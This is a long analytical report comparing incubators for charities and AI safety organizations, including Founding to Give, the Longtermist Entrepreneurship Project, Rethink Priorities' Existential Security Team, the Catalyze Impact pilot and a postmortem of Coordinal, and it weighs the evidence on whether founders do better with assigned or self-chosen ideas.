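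There is also little evidence on how readily founders give up a bad idea. In the experiment, teams that had chosen only their idea were no more confident about it than teams with an assigned one. Overconfidence appeared only when students had also chosen their friends as teammates. So having thought of an idea doesn't seem to be enough to make people overrate it, at least over 11 weeks. But none of the teams had to decide whether to shut down, which is much harder after several years and a few hires.

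The Maternal Health Initiative's founders closed their charity when the evidence turned against it, as one would hope people with an assigned idea would do. But this is only one case, and some founders give up their own ideas too. An assigned idea can even be harder to doubt, because founders who are new to a field may assume that the researchers who recommended the idea and the experts who reviewed it know better than they do.

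### Founding to Give

Ambitious Impact (AIM) has also tried letting founders choose their own ideas. In 2024 it announced Founding to Give, a program for people who wanted to start fast-growing companies and donate much of the proceeds. Participants promised to give effective charities at least half of whatever they personally earned above $1 million from selling their company. AIM estimated that founders would donate an average of $1 million a year, with a median of $130,000. It hoped some of the money would help charities through the difficult years after their seed grants. It also expected to support more founders this way, because companies don't compete with charities for the same limited donations.

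One commenter who admired CE doubted that its method would work for companies, because a great many people search for profitable ideas, while good charity ideas are often neglected. AIM largely agreed and replied that it didn't plan to do much research on specific ideas, at least at first. It said that companies get faster and clearer feedback than charities and often change their plans until they find something customers want. It thought it could add more by selecting good people and helping them find a co-founder.

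The same organization researches ideas for months when it starts charities, but mostly let founders choose the idea when it started companies. The two approaches are consistent if customers quickly expose a bad business idea and nothing exposes a bad charity as quickly.

*AIM's Founding to Give Program* (Baas and T.K., 2026) reports that by June 2026, Founding to Give had received more than 3,000 applications over two cohorts, selected 38 founders and launched 24 startups. Direct costs were about £260,000 per cohort. AIM was impressed with the founders, some of whom went on to Entrepreneur First, Y Combinator and similar programs. But it decided not to run a third round, because the best versions of the program would have needed different skills and contacts, and because it wanted to concentrate on charities.

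The program seems to have greatly increased what founders promised to give. They pledged 50% of the proceeds from a sale and said they would otherwise have donated about 10%. The program seems to have had less effect on whether they started a company, since the median founder had already put the chance of doing so within three years at 65–75%. How much money the pledges produce will depend on how the companies do. Baas thought one successful sale would cover the program's costs, and a commenter expected to know within two to five years whether the program had worked.

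An open choice of ideas also seems to make it harder to match co-founders. The program's 38 participants started 24 startups, so at least ten of the startups must have had just one founder from the program, unless somebody started more than one. Some of these founders may have found a partner elsewhere. When eight people choose from a list of four ideas, some of them will want the same one, but if they all bring their own ideas, there may be no overlap.

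Baas and T.K. now recommend narrower programs, on subjects such as healthcare in India or faster clinical trials, partly because these would make it easier to find a suitable co-founder. Such programs would be problem-first incubators. Baas and T.K. found that companies that do a lot of good directly tend to come from a few fields where doing good also makes money. AIM also plans to research ideas for organizations that could cover some of their costs by selling something, such as technology that improves animal welfare and also benefits farmers. Because these organizations would need donations to get started, AIM will hold them to the same standard as its charities.

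### Without customers

The student experiment probably applies best to the early stage of a charity, when founders have to persuade donors to fund a plan, since it measured almost the same thing. It applies less well to how much good the charity eventually does, because a persuasive pitch can describe a program that doesn't work.

Assigned ideas could still be the better choice even on a pessimistic reading of the experiment. The judges gave about 2.2 times as much imaginary money to teams that chose their idea as to teams that chose nothing. If charities' results differed by the same factor, an assigned idea would have to be more than 2.2 times as good as the founder's own to be worth taking. This looks achievable in global health. In the estimates that AIM's handbook cites, the best intervention was 60 times as cost-effective as the median one. Some of that gap is error, but a careful researcher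 should often be able to find something twice as good as what a newcomer would think of.

If researchers can't tell which ideas are better, an assigned idea has no advantage to make up for whatever the founder loses in motivation or knowledge.

It also matters whether anyone will correct a mistake later. A charity has no customers to lose, so it can continue for as long as donors believe in it, but it can at least count deaths or pregnancies. A research group may have no comparable measure. It can work on the wrong question and still publish papers, hire good people and satisfy its funder, especially if the funder suggested the question. Founders who choose their own question face the same problem, so the lack of customers isn't in itself a reason to prefer their ideas. But it makes the first choice more important, whoever makes it, because the founders may get little help in discovering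 that it was wrong.

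## What happened when two teams tried this for existential risk projects?

Before today's AI safety incubators existed, two teams tried to start new organizations to reduce existential risks. These are threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can control. Both teams subscribed to longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important things people can do today. Each spent at least two years of staff time, ended with about one funded project, and published a frank account of why it stopped.

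### A year of experiments

Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project from April 2020 to May 2021, mainly with money from Open Philanthropy. They spent about $300,000 and tried several kinds of support to see which were worth continuing.

The team began by looking for potential founders. Two surveys in June 2020 drew more than 250 replies from founders and would-be founders. Fewer than 25 had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and longtermist work, and 40 long interviews the next year produced a similar result. The bar wasn't especially high, since the team had in mind about two or three years' experience in each. But the team had done little to promote the surveys and suspected that it had missed many people.

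That summer Leung also advised three existing startups. The founders rated the sessions highly, but Leung concluded that they would have had most of the same discussions anyway. The team knew of fewer than 20 longtermist startups, and the best could already find help, so it decided to focus on creating new ones.

In the fall, ten people joined a ten-week, part-time fellowship. They arrived without a fixed idea and spent about 16 hours a week looking for one, with coaching and introductions to advisors. One person dropped out, and the other nine ended up as two pairs and five people working alone. Five of these seven pairs and individuals applied for grants of up to $100,000. The panel of funders made offers to three and turned down two.

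The panel offered Josh Jacobson the most, $53,000 for six months, to research practical ways to keep people safe and productive, such as cleaner indoor air and preparation for earthquakes or nuclear war. He accepted and was doing the research when the team published its account in 2021. The panel offered a second group $30,000 to explore ways of expanding the effective altruism movement, but its members chose opportunities that would do more for their careers. The panel also invited one person to apply for $16,000 toward a career change, but that person found a job instead.

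The funders had plenty of money but kept the sums small because they didn't fully trust the fellows to succeed on their own and preferred short grants with frequent checks. The team later admitted it had been too enthusiastic about the fellows and had not questioned them hard enough about the limits of their expertise. The fellowship had taken about $80,000 and 1,300 hours of staff and advisor time to produce one research project by one person.

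Most of the recent participants in CE's program got funding, but they worked full-time and chose from researched ideas, so the comparison is a little unfair. The team's own results led it to favor similar conditions for a second fellowship, with more hours, more co-founder matching, and perhaps ideas that had already been vetted.

### Willing founders, unready ideas

In spring 2021 the team switched to choosing ideas first and then looking for people to take them on. It picked 15 ideas from a long list it had compiled from published and private sources. For each one it sought an "idea patron", a respected member of the effective altruism community who could advise the founder. The team asked the patrons what their projects needed, then looked for founders.

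The team approached about 50 people, and 90% replied. About 22% were happy to advise, and 24%, or about 12 people, applied to be the founder. That is a high rate for an unexpected invitation to build somebody else's organization. The team also found some promising candidates for every idea, including those that required specialized experience. But applying is much easier than founding, so some of the 12 might have backed out later.

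Only one of the 15 ideas reached the stage where a patron assessed candidates. About 80% of the potential patrons were interested at first, but 44% decided the timing was wrong, and 22% became less enthusiastic as they discussed their ideas in more detail.

This loss of enthusiasm is understandable, because most of the ideas came with only one sentence to a few paragraphs of explanation. When the team and the patrons thought them through, some turned out to be several years too early, and others needed a research project before anyone could sensibly found an organization. Unlike CE, this team was recruiting for ideas that nobody had studied closely. The pilot therefore shows that a list of ideas needs much more work before it yields organizations ready to launch, but it doesn't rule out that more research would have produced some.

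Research alone might not have been enough, however. When the team asked experts which projects mattered most, the majority said it depended on who was available to run them. A researcher can estimate what a vaccination program would achieve if somebody competent ran it, and the incubator can then recruit someone to do so. But if an idea is good only when a particular person runs it, the incubator has to find that person before it can judge the idea.

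The incubator's own future was also in doubt. Most patrons wanted the founders to have continuing support, which the team couldn't promise. One of its three members had left the previous fall for a job that seemed more valuable, another was going to graduate school, and the third didn't want to continue alone. The team closed the project in May 2021, mostly for what they described as personal reasons, though they acknowledged that some of them might have stayed if the work had looked more promising. A few of the 15 ideas may have stalled only because nobody would be there to keep working on them.

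The team's pilot ran out of usable ideas first, but with better ideas it might soon have run short of founders instead. The team trusted very few people to carry out an ambitious project in AI or biosecurity, and expected talent to be a serious constraint on any future incubator.

### Was the project too cautious?

The team advised others not to build a Y Combinator for longtermists. It counted hundreds of potential founders, compared with tens of thousands in the technology industry. It also noted that investors in a failed startup lose only their money, while a badly run existential risk project could do harm that outweighs the good it would have done if it had succeeded.

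An1lam, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that the project hadn't been entrepreneurial enough. An1lam argued that nobody would need an incubator if experienced longtermist founders were common, and that the founders of GiveWell and similar organizations had generally not done anything like it before. An1lam thought the worry about harm was real but overblown, and wanted funders to ask whether their projects as a group would do good on balance. The commenter also noticed that the team most valued skills that effective altruists already liked to use, such as research, strategic thinking and introspection. An1lam would have preferred founders to launch something early and then improve it.

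Leung accepted part of this. The team had meant only that few people were ready to found a substantial organization right away, which was a reason to build a community around the others or bring them in-house. Leung would also support a risky project if its founders had thought carefully about the dangers and had reasonable ways to limit them. But Leung still thought that longtermist ideas need more research and expert advice at the beginning, and rarely fit the usual startup path of finding a product that customers want and then expanding. An1lam answered that they agreed much more than they disagreed.

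Another commenter used Dropbox to explain why experience might matter more for existential risk projects. When Dropbox began, nobody was an expert on storing files online, so its founders could become the experts by working on it. Newcomers to AI or biosecurity can't catch up that way, and people may not want to let them try if a mistake could be catastrophic.

An1lam was probably right that the team overvalued experience. CE has launched charities with founders who knew nothing about global health, including the college student from Arizona. But those founders started with a researched plan and could soon count patients or vaccinations. Advice to launch early and improve is less useful to someone who won't know for years whether the project is helping.

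### From 300 ideas to one founding team

The research organization Rethink Priorities created its Existential Security Team in early 2022 to look for "megaprojects" that could put very large sums to good use. That November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and longtermists lost one of their biggest sources of money. The team's leader then set out a more modest plan to spend 65% of the team's time helping people start new projects (Snodin, 2023). The team would research ideas and recruit founders for them, look for unusually talented founders and fit projects to them, and try paying a founder in residence. In practice, it mostly researched ideas and recruited founders for them.

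The team gathered about 300 ideas, about 80% of them from outside. Three researchers scored the ideas with a weighted factor model, spending about two minutes on each idea, and asked one or two experts in each field to comment on the best. One researcher then spent about half an hour on each of the top 30. Rethink Priorities published 20 of the results after leaving out some that were confidential, sensitive or especially risky. It guessed that it had a 40% chance of dropping any one of the 20 after another five to ten hours of work.

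The team then studied 19 ideas seriously and looked for founders for four of them. One of the four had a founding team by the end of the year, according to Snodin's retrospective.

| | Matchmaking pilot, 2021 | Existential Security Team, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas at the start | 15 | about 300 |
| Ideas studied seriously | no count | 19 |
| Ideas taken to founder search | no count | 4 |
| Ideas that reached a full assessment of candidates | 1 | 1 |
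| Founding teams | none reported | 1 |
| Staff time | about 2 years, including the project's other programs | about 2.5 years |

The Existential Security Team was about as selective as CE in choosing ideas, but CE does much better at finding founders for them. CE's first cohort took on five of the seven recommended ideas, while only one of the Existential Security Team's four got founders. This is partly because CE's founders choose from a shared list, so one round of recruitment serves every idea. The Existential Security Team had to run a separate search for each project, and it completed only one full search.

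Snodin estimated that five full-time people with similar skills could launch about two projects a year. That is 2.5 staff-years per project, the same as the team's rate so far. This figure excludes 0.4 staff-years spent on an AI advocacy project that grew out of the research and that the team ran itself. Snodin believed this project had done some good, but gave few details.

### The project that launched

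The idea that attracted founders was to encourage students worried about AI to go into US policy careers. Rethink Priorities (2023) advertised a stipend of $4,500 to $6,500 a month, guaranteed money for a pilot, and help with research and operations. It suggested a campus policy competition as a first step and left much of the strategy open. The founders therefore received a goal and a starting point, which is much less guidance than CE gives its founders.

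Rethink Priorities chose Coby Joseph, who had started a university nonprofit that raised $300,000 for charity, and Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer who had worked on climate and nuclear law and at a legal software startup. Rethink Priorities paired them through a hiring process, so they had never worked together, even on trial projects like CE's. It knew the partnership might fail and planned to monitor it.

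*Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US* received $25,000 through Manifund, a website where donors discuss and fund projects in public, to run a pilot event. The donor, Renan Araujo, disclosed that he had been on the team that came up with the idea and was going to help oversee the project, so his grant is weak evidence of what an independent funder would have thought. He gave partly because the founders were due to start in January 2024 and other grantmakers couldn't decide by then. Rethink Priorities promised up to $50,000 of its own money to cover the founders for up to four months while it looked for more funding.

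The project seems to have lasted. In late 2025 Saxena was co-director of the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which works with people in law and policy. Vista had held an academic workshop and hired a director of program strategy, and it was still using Rethink Priorities for hiring and administration. If Vista did grow out of the student project, as Saxena's role suggests, the founders have departed somewhat from the original plan. It is harder to tell how many people have gone into AI policy because of their work.

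Rethink Priorities had an earlier success with Condor Camp, a program for talented Brazilian students that began differently. The organization's *Existential Security Incubation* describes how Condor Camp started as one of Araujo's research projects. He ran the pilot himself and experimented for a year before Carmen Medina took over as director. Medina could judge a program that was already running, unlike Joseph and Saxena, who had to take on one that nobody had tried. Condor still exists, with Araujo as an adviser, according to *Renan Araujo*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). He now directs programs at IAPS, which began as a team inside Rethink Priorities.

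### Why the team stopped

Snodin announced at the end of 2023 that the team would stop looking for outside founders by default. The team had launched its project only a couple of months late, and Snodin was less worried about slow progress than about money, the difficulty of AI projects and the supply of founders.

Funders set a higher bar than he expected and took longer to decide. This made it hard to offer founders any security. It also weakened the case for incubation, because a new organization adds less when it has to compete with existing ones for scarce money. Funders were also skeptical of incubators. Some wondered whether founders do well with ideas that other people have worked out. Others weren't sure that the field needed more projects, or that a fairly junior team of generalists would be good at finding outstanding founders.

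The team had also made its job harder by deciding, a couple of months in, to work only on AI. Snodin still thought this was the right choice, because growing public concern had made progress on AI risk look more achievable. But the team knew less about AI than about some other areas, such as how society could recover from a disaster. AI projects rarely had a product or quick feedback, so experience running a business was less useful. Founders needed to know the field, have good contacts and strongly want to reduce the risk, because a careless project could do harm. Some of the ideas also seemed better suited to an existing organization than to a new one.

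Few candidates for the policy project had the knowledge of US policy careers that the team wanted. Snodin had also hoped for more good leads from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. He was rightly unsure of his verdict on the supply of founders, because it rested largely on one search to fill a job with little financial security. The 2020 survey gives his verdict some support, although it may also have missed people.

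Finding good projects was also harder than the team had expected. It spent many hours on ideas that it eventually rejected, and at least once it found that an area was crowded after a fairly thorough search had suggested a gap. One idea on its published list was a comprehensive database of AI incidents, although one database already existed and several organizations, including the OECD, were working on others. Muehlhauser was still asking for a sturdier incident-reporting system at the end of 2025, which shows that a funder can still see a gap where several groups are already working.

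Snodin came to regret relying on weighted factor models. As he remembered it, the scores mostly matched what the researchers already thought, and they had assigned them before they properly understood the projects. He would rather have spent the time learning how the leading people in AI risk saw the field, or building up deep knowledge and contacts in one area, such as US policy, before considering any ideas. He recognized that relying on experts could lead to bias and groupthink, but thought their knowledge more than made up for it.

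AIM is more wary of experts than Snodin's team was, but both positions are reasonable given the evidence each team had. AIM's researchers can often check an expert's opinion against trials, while Snodin's researchers had little to check it against besides the opinions of other experts.

### The approaches they didn't try

Snodin listed several methods the team hadn't tested but that he still thought were promising. One was a founder-in-residence program. The team had asked donors on Manifund to fund a 12-month contract so that someone could explore an area before choosing a project. Austin Chen, who also approved the student project's grant, doubted it would work well. He knew of no outstanding technology company that had started this way, and he recalled that a Y Combinator batch whose founders had applied without ideas seemed to have gone badly. Snodin replied that Rethink Priorities would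 learn more from a trial than from further theorizing, but the trial never happened.

Rethink Priorities has since offered something similar in animal welfare. *RP is looking for project founders in neglected animal areas* invites applications from people who want to start organizations for insects, shrimp and other neglected animals, or on AI's effects on animals. Applicants don't need to have an idea already, and they may receive three to six months of funding.

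Snodin had also suggested a cohort program like CE's. Catalyze Impact has now run one for AI safety, and its pilot produced 11 organizations from more than 200 applicants, according to Longterm Wiki.

Other groups have taken up Snodin's suggestion of searching more actively for founders. The Future of Life Foundation's *Founder Search and Recruitment Lead* describes a plan to identify missing organizations, then recruit and fund people to start three to five of them a year. Muehlhauser's active grantmaking is another example, and it includes Snodin's idea of tailoring projects to promising founders. Coefficient Giving's open call may also attract some of the conventional entrepreneurs Snodin wanted to reach.

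Snodin expected money for AI projects to become much easier to find within one or two years. He seems to have been about right, since by December 2025 Muehlhauser was complaining that too few promising people applied for funding. Easier funding removes one of the team's main reasons for stopping, but founders are still scarce and AI projects still provide little feedback early on. Rethink Priorities nevertheless planned to return to this work in 2026, with a new AI strategy team that would look for gaps in the field and help start projects to fill them.

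## How do today's AI safety incubators divide the choice of idea, and what have they produced?

In an early call for participants, Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit that starts AI safety organizations, described its planned pilot as similar to CE's program. Catalyze's founder, Alexandra Bos, had reached roughly the top 3% of more than 1,000 applicants to CE. The pilot kept CE's trial projects, co-founder matching and network of seed donors, but let founders choose their own ideas. When applications opened in 2024, Catalyze asked for people who had at least a preliminary plan for an organization or would join someone who did.

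Most AI safety programs of the past two years have made the same choice. BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, offers a week in which pairs try working as co-founders. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that houses more than 25 organizations, used to run an incubator and now runs a residency for founders. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, also pays some researchers to develop their own agendas, which can lead to a new organization.

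A smaller group begins with an idea or a problem. The Future of Life Foundation decides what organizations are missing and gets them founded. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, publishes project plans in a series called The Launch Sequence and helps find people to lead them. Halcyon Futures challenges accomplished people to take on large problems and helps them set up organizations, according to Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*.

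| Program | Who supplies the idea | Length | Size | Money and equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Foundation | The foundation | – | Aims for 3–5 organizations a year | Funds the founders |
| The Launch Sequence | Outside authors, with IFP selecting and editing | 8–14 weeks to write a plan | 16 plans in 2025 | $10,000 per author, no ownership |
| Halcyon Futures | Halcyon and the leader it recruits | – | More than 20 organizations in two years | Grants and venture investments |
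| Catalyze pilot | Founders | About 3 months | 11 organizations | Stipend on request, plus pitches to donors and investors |
| BlueDot Incubator Week | Founders, with help | 5 days | 50 people so far | Up to $200,000 in grants |
| Constellation Founders Residency | Founders, before they arrive | 6 months | 3–6 teams | No funding, no equity |
| MATS Residency | Researchers | 6–24 months | Up to 30 people a year | Salary of $155,000–$285,000 |
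| Generator Residency | Residents and their advisors | 3 months | 27 people | – |

The programs that start with an idea look for a leader one project at a time, as Rethink Priorities did, while those that run cohorts leave the idea largely to the participants. None of them follows CE in researching a set of ideas in depth and then letting a whole cohort choose among them.

Some programs also look more like ordinary startup accelerators. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organizations, lists Seldon Lab, which lasts 12 weeks, and 5050, which the investment firm Fifty Years runs for 12 to 14 weeks. *Find funding fast* advertises a software incubator that offers seed money, advice and a place to work. The post's argument is partly commercial: AI safety charities are about to have a great deal of money and can spend some of it on software from companies.

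### Plans in search of a leader

The first Launch Sequence, in 2025, contained 16 proposals for things that America needs in order to prepare for advanced AI and that nobody will build fast enough by default. IFP now accepts pitches of 200 to 400 words from anyone, all year round. If IFP likes a pitch, it asks for an outline and then helps the author turn it into a plan of under 2,000 words, with comments from outside experts. Someone who has an idea but no time to write it up gets $1,000 if another author writes it up and IFP publishes the result.

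After publication, IFP introduces the author to funders and helps headhunt a leader. It prefers authors to lead their own projects but doesn't require it. A specialist can therefore contribute an idea without leaving a good job, and IFP can draw on private knowledge that CE's generalist researchers often lack. The plans are much thinner than CE's reports. An author has to explain how many lives or dollars are at stake and why the market won't solve the problem, but the plan doesn't have to meet a cost-effectiveness threshold.

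IFP's own account of what happened to the 2025 proposals is encouraging about the ideas but offers much less evidence about recruiting leaders. One proposal inspired a billion-dollar program at the National Science Foundation and a bipartisan bill. Another led to a philanthropic fund that buys technical documents from biotech companies. The people who wrote six of the proposals are continuing the work at organizations such as DARPA (the US military's research agency) and RAND, which they may well have done anyway. Only one case involves a possible new nonprofit with a named founder. Herbie Bradley, who wrote the proposal, won grants to explore starting an organization that would remove a common type of security flaw from widely used software. None of IFP's examples involves someone it recruited to lead another person's plan.

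A government program may be better than a new charity if the aim is to get the work done. But The Launch Sequence has so far added little to what the two earlier attempts showed about whether strangers will take over a ready-made idea in AI safety.

Halcyon reports a larger total. Its founder, Mike McCormick, a former venture capitalist, says that in two years it helped founders launch more than 20 organizations and companies and raise over $300 million in further funding. These outputs show that Halcyon can find people whom other funders and investors want to back. That is useful, but a company can raise a lot of money without making AI safer.

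The total may also depend heavily on one company. An episode of the Delphi Podcast with McCormick discusses Halcyon's career grants into interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) and the company Goodfire. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announces a $150 million funding round at a valuation of $1.25 billion. That round alone equals half of McCormick's total, although he may have calculated it before the round closed. Goodfire has clearly lasted and grown, but it is weaker evidence for supplying founders with ideas, because a career grant supports a person while they find out what to do.

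### Lists of wanted projects

Many ideas for AI safety organizations have already been published. In late 2022, a future co-founder of Catalyze collected online lists of projects that someone should start and published them as *Impactful side projects and organizations to start*. *List of lists of project ideas in AI Safety* collects more recent material, mostly from 2024 onward. IFP's call for pitches includes dozens of examples, from secure computing clusters to nasal sprays that block infections. Coefficient Giving's list, described earlier, is another source of ideas.

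These lists are equivalent to the output of CE's first stage. They mix good and bad ideas, and readers have to do the remaining stages alone. In 2021, the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project found that many such ideas fail when someone thinks them through.

Some funders doubt that they can list the best projects in advance. EA Funds, which is launching a fund for work on transformative AI, expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have known to ask for. EA Funds wants people to apply, but its forecast is reasonable in a field that changes so fast.

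Founders who choose their own ideas often pick something on the lists anyway. IFP wants tamper-proof hardware modules and new ways to inspect AI chips. TamperSec, one of the Catalyze organizations, had been working on hardware of this kind since September 2024, before IFP's call. Muehlhauser's wish list at Coefficient Giving included technology to verify a treaty on AI, and some of BlueDot's alumni are working on ways to track undeclared computing power for that purpose. The founders may have read the same documents as the funders, or talked to the same few experts. Letting AI safety founders choose their own ideas probably changes which problems they work on less than one might expect.

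### Five days or six months

BlueDot's *Incubator Week* is the shortest of these programs. Participants come to San Francisco for five days, all expenses paid, and are supposed to bring a friend, colleague or early co-founder. They need to know the field but can arrive without an idea. Together they work out how AI might cause serious harm, look for something that would help, and test it on experts and the rest of the group. Then they can pitch to BlueDot, which gives successful teams up to $200,000 within two weeks.

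Unlike CE, which pairs strangers, BlueDot assumes that an applicant probably already knows a good co-founder. Its pairs therefore choose both their teammate and their idea, the combination that was associated with overconfidence in the German student experiment. They are much more experienced than those students, and unlike them, they have experts and other founders spend several days looking for problems with the plan. However, a week gives them little time to find out whether a friend is also a good business partner.

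BlueDot reports that 50 people have taken part and have raised more than $10 million in outside funding. That averages more than $200,000 per participant, although two or three large grants could account for most of it. Like Halcyon's figure, the total is a measure of output. It shows that funders other than BlueDot thought the projects worth paying for, but not whether the organizations will still exist in two years. BlueDot doesn't report how many organizations share the money.

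Constellation has moved toward later-stage founders. Its earlier incubator lasted four months, accepted people year-round, and welcomed "pre-idea entrepreneurs". The new Founders Residency, which starts in January 2027, is only for people who have settled on a plan and tested it with others who know the area. Constellation says that people exploring ideas and established organizations already have plenty of support. It wants to help those in between, who may have some money and the beginnings of a team but lack the staff or contacts to go further. The residency has no curriculum, but teams get desks, a staff adviser, and introductions to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more.

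By the definitions used here, Constellation's residency is closer to an accelerator than an incubator. Constellation expects most teams to have funding before they arrive, so its graduates will probably survive at a higher rate than Catalyze's or BlueDot's even if the residency does nothing for them. Survival rates are therefore not a fair way to compare the programs.

The MATS Residency is the closest program in the field to the founder-in-residence program that Snodin suggested but never got to try. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes three tracks, one of which can end in raising money and launching an organization. Residents get a salary for 6 to 24 months to pursue their own research. MATS also has a shorter founding and field-building track, in which Halcyon's staff act as mentors and suggest projects. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*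 mentions projects on recruiting systems and ways to bring more people into the field, which would support Halcyon's own work.

### The Catalyze pilot

Catalyze Impact published targets for its pilot in a 2023 funding proposal, about a year before the program began, so at least some of them can be checked. It proposed a three-month program for up to 20 people, with one month online and two in London, for $635,000. It thought it could run a reduced version for $260,000. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000 and decided to go ahead with an adjusted program, which ran from November 2024 to February 2025, with the first two months online and only the last part in London.

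When the program ended, Catalyze Impact introduced its eleven organizations with their plans and the money they were looking for.

| Organization | Field | Founders named | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Control of AI agents | 2 | $400,000 |
| Luthien | Control of AI models | 1 | $500,000 |
| Lyra Research | Automated safety research | 1 | $100,000 |
| Jacques Thibodeau's unnamed company | Automated safety research | 1 | $400,000 |
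| TamperSec | Hardware security | 1 | Up to $2 million |
| Netholabs | Brain emulation | 3 | No figure |
| More Light | Protection of insiders who speak up | 1 | About $700,000 |
| Live Theory | Research methods | 1 | $100,000–$500,000 |
| Anchor Research | Tests of long-running AI agents | 1 | $50,000–$200,000 |
| Aintelope | Brain-inspired alignment | 2 | 475,000 (no currency given) |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for AI company staff | 2 | $264,000 |

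These organizations do very different work. One records the brains of mice, and another arranges lawyers for people in conflict with AI companies. CE's researchers would have struggled to compare them using a common unit. The proposal described a panel of experts with diverse opinions who would judge how clear a plan's path to impact was, how far it could grow and how promising they found it. This was a check on the founders' ideas, but a much lighter one than CE's.

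Leaving the ideas to founders also produced some duplication. Two people wanted to automate safety research, and two organizations were working on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they try to cause harm. An incubator with its own list would normally offer each idea to one team. Duplication can be useful because a second team may succeed where the first fails, but the two people interested in automating safety research soon began working together.

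Seven of the eleven organizations had only one named founder, even though matching co-founders was one of the program's main purposes. AIM's Founding to Give seems to have had the same difficulty matching participants who brought their own ideas.

| Target set in 2023 | What Catalyze or the founders have reported |
|---|---|
| At least 8 researchers and 8 entrepreneurs take part | 16 founders named at launch |
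| At least 30% of organizations raise over $1 million within a year | Amounts for three organizations, the largest about $190,000 |
| Good research within two years, such as four papers at leading conferences | Not due until early 2027 |
| Over 80% of graduates would recommend the program | 85% rated the London phase at least three times as valuable as their alternative |
| At least 3 in 5 participants still work with a co-founder from the program four months later | Up to 11 of 16, on generous assumptions |

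The co-founder figure includes all four teams with more than one founder, on the assumption that they met through the program and stayed together for four months. It also includes the two researchers who teamed up. Any participants who left without an organization would lower the share, so Catalyze may have missed this target or narrowly met it.

The funding target now looks unrealistic. To reach 30%, four of the eleven organizations would have had to raise more than $1 million by early 2026. Ten of them named the sum they wanted, and only TamperSec wanted that much. Even if those ten had raised exactly what they asked for, and Netholabs, which named no sum, had raised several million, only two organizations would have passed $1 million. Some may have sought more money later in the year. But Catalyze had set its target for large research groups, while most of its founders planned to hire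 only a few people.

Catalyze's 2025 report on the pilot highlights three promising organizations. Luthien raised nearly $190,000 from Catalyze's network within two months, 38% of its target. Coordinal Research, which combined the two automated research projects, raised $110,000, about 22% of their combined target. Wiser Human received $15,000, less than 4% of its target. Catalyze chose these examples, so the average was probably lower.

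CE's teams do far better with their seed donors, partly because of who chose the idea. A CE donor reads a proposal that builds on weeks of research by people the donor trusts. According to *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*, Catalyze asks its donors and investors for only 2 to 10 hours per round. In that time, a donor to the pilot would have had to form a view on hardware security, brain emulation and whistleblowing, relying on little besides the founders' own case.

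Results after the first grants are known for only some of the eleven. Luthien's founder, Jai Dhyani, said that within three months of the program's end Luthien had enough money for more than a year and was close to a first working product. Wiser Human used material from the program in larger grant applications. AI Leadership Collective seems to have changed direction, since one of its founders, Cecilia Callas, was soon describing a seed-funded project in AI safety communications. Catalyze's report gives no results for TamperSec, Netholabs, More Light, Live Theory, Anchor Research or Aintelope. Any success at TamperSec would be hard to credit to the program, since its founder was already working on it full-time before the program and had help from three other funders and programs.

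In Catalyze Impact's *Catalyze is hiring* (2025), the main evidence of success is that participants said the program either made their organization possible or saved them 11 months on average. Founders can judge whether advice was useful much better than they can estimate what they would have done without it, and they are likely to be generous just after an intense program. The estimate also doesn't show whether an organization was worth starting. Catalyze planned to run several programs a year from 2026, each aimed at particular gaps in the field, which would move it a little closer to choosing the problem for founders.

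### Why Coordinal closed

Coordinal is the only organization from the pilot whose whole history is public, thanks to Ronak Mehta's *Coordinal: A Postmortem* (2026). After leaving a job as a machine learning engineer, Mehta applied to Catalyze in the fall of 2024. For the application, Mehta built a rough weighted factor model to compare ideas, and it pointed to automated safety research, which looked tractable and badly neglected. CE's researchers use the same method, but Mehta applied it quickly and alone, with no team to challenge the scores.

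Mehta's first partnership in the program broke up in January 2025. Mehta then began working with Thibodeau, and Coordinal Research brought together Lyra Research and a project called Vectis AI. Coordinal planned a platform where a safety researcher could describe an experiment in a sentence, and AI agents would run it and write a report.

Coordinal's two founders pitched unsuccessfully to four grantmakers in the first half of 2025. In April, a funder who had turned them both down at Catalyze's pitch round joined a few others in providing $125,000 in return for a right to future shares. A CE charity receives only slightly more and expects to run for about a year. Coordinal had to spend more than half of the money on computing and contractors, and the rest would have paid two salaries in the San Francisco area for at most six months. Mehta now suspects that small grants can do more harm than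 good in this field, because they keep founders going without enough money to do the work.

In the fall the pair joined Fifty Years' 5050 program to see whether Coordinal could be a business. Mehta says everyone in the program's AI safety group learned that investors would fund security products, and that founders who wanted their money had to give up much of their original safety aim. Mehta and Thibodeau split in October. Mehta found another co-founder in November, Mehta's third partner in about 15 months, and they parted in January 2026.

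Mehta then spent a month improving Coordinal's results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624, and the computing cost about $30,000. The platform went less well, and a friend who tried it couldn't work out how to use it. Mehta was burned out and decided to stop unless somebody funded the project. Coefficient Giving had shown interest in an organization that would use AI to replicate research, so Mehta sent it a one-year budget of $1 million. The funder declined in April, citing a lack of research experience.

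The refusal was the immediate cause of the closure, but money might only have delayed it. While Coordinal was building its tools, AI companies were building similar ones for general use. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, made one of Coordinal's early systems unnecessary and later took over the function of another. Newer models soon matched or beat the RE-Bench scores. At its launch, Lyra predicted that AI would be able to do most engineering and research work within six months. If that was roughly right, commercial products were going to do much of what Lyra planned, even if nobody built tools specifically for safety researchers.

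In the terms Kagel uses for charities, this was at least partly a failure of the idea. Mehta also blames execution, and regrets trying to do three people's jobs, showing the work to almost nobody, and delaying the benchmark results by six to ten months. Earlier results might have been impressive enough to win over a funder.

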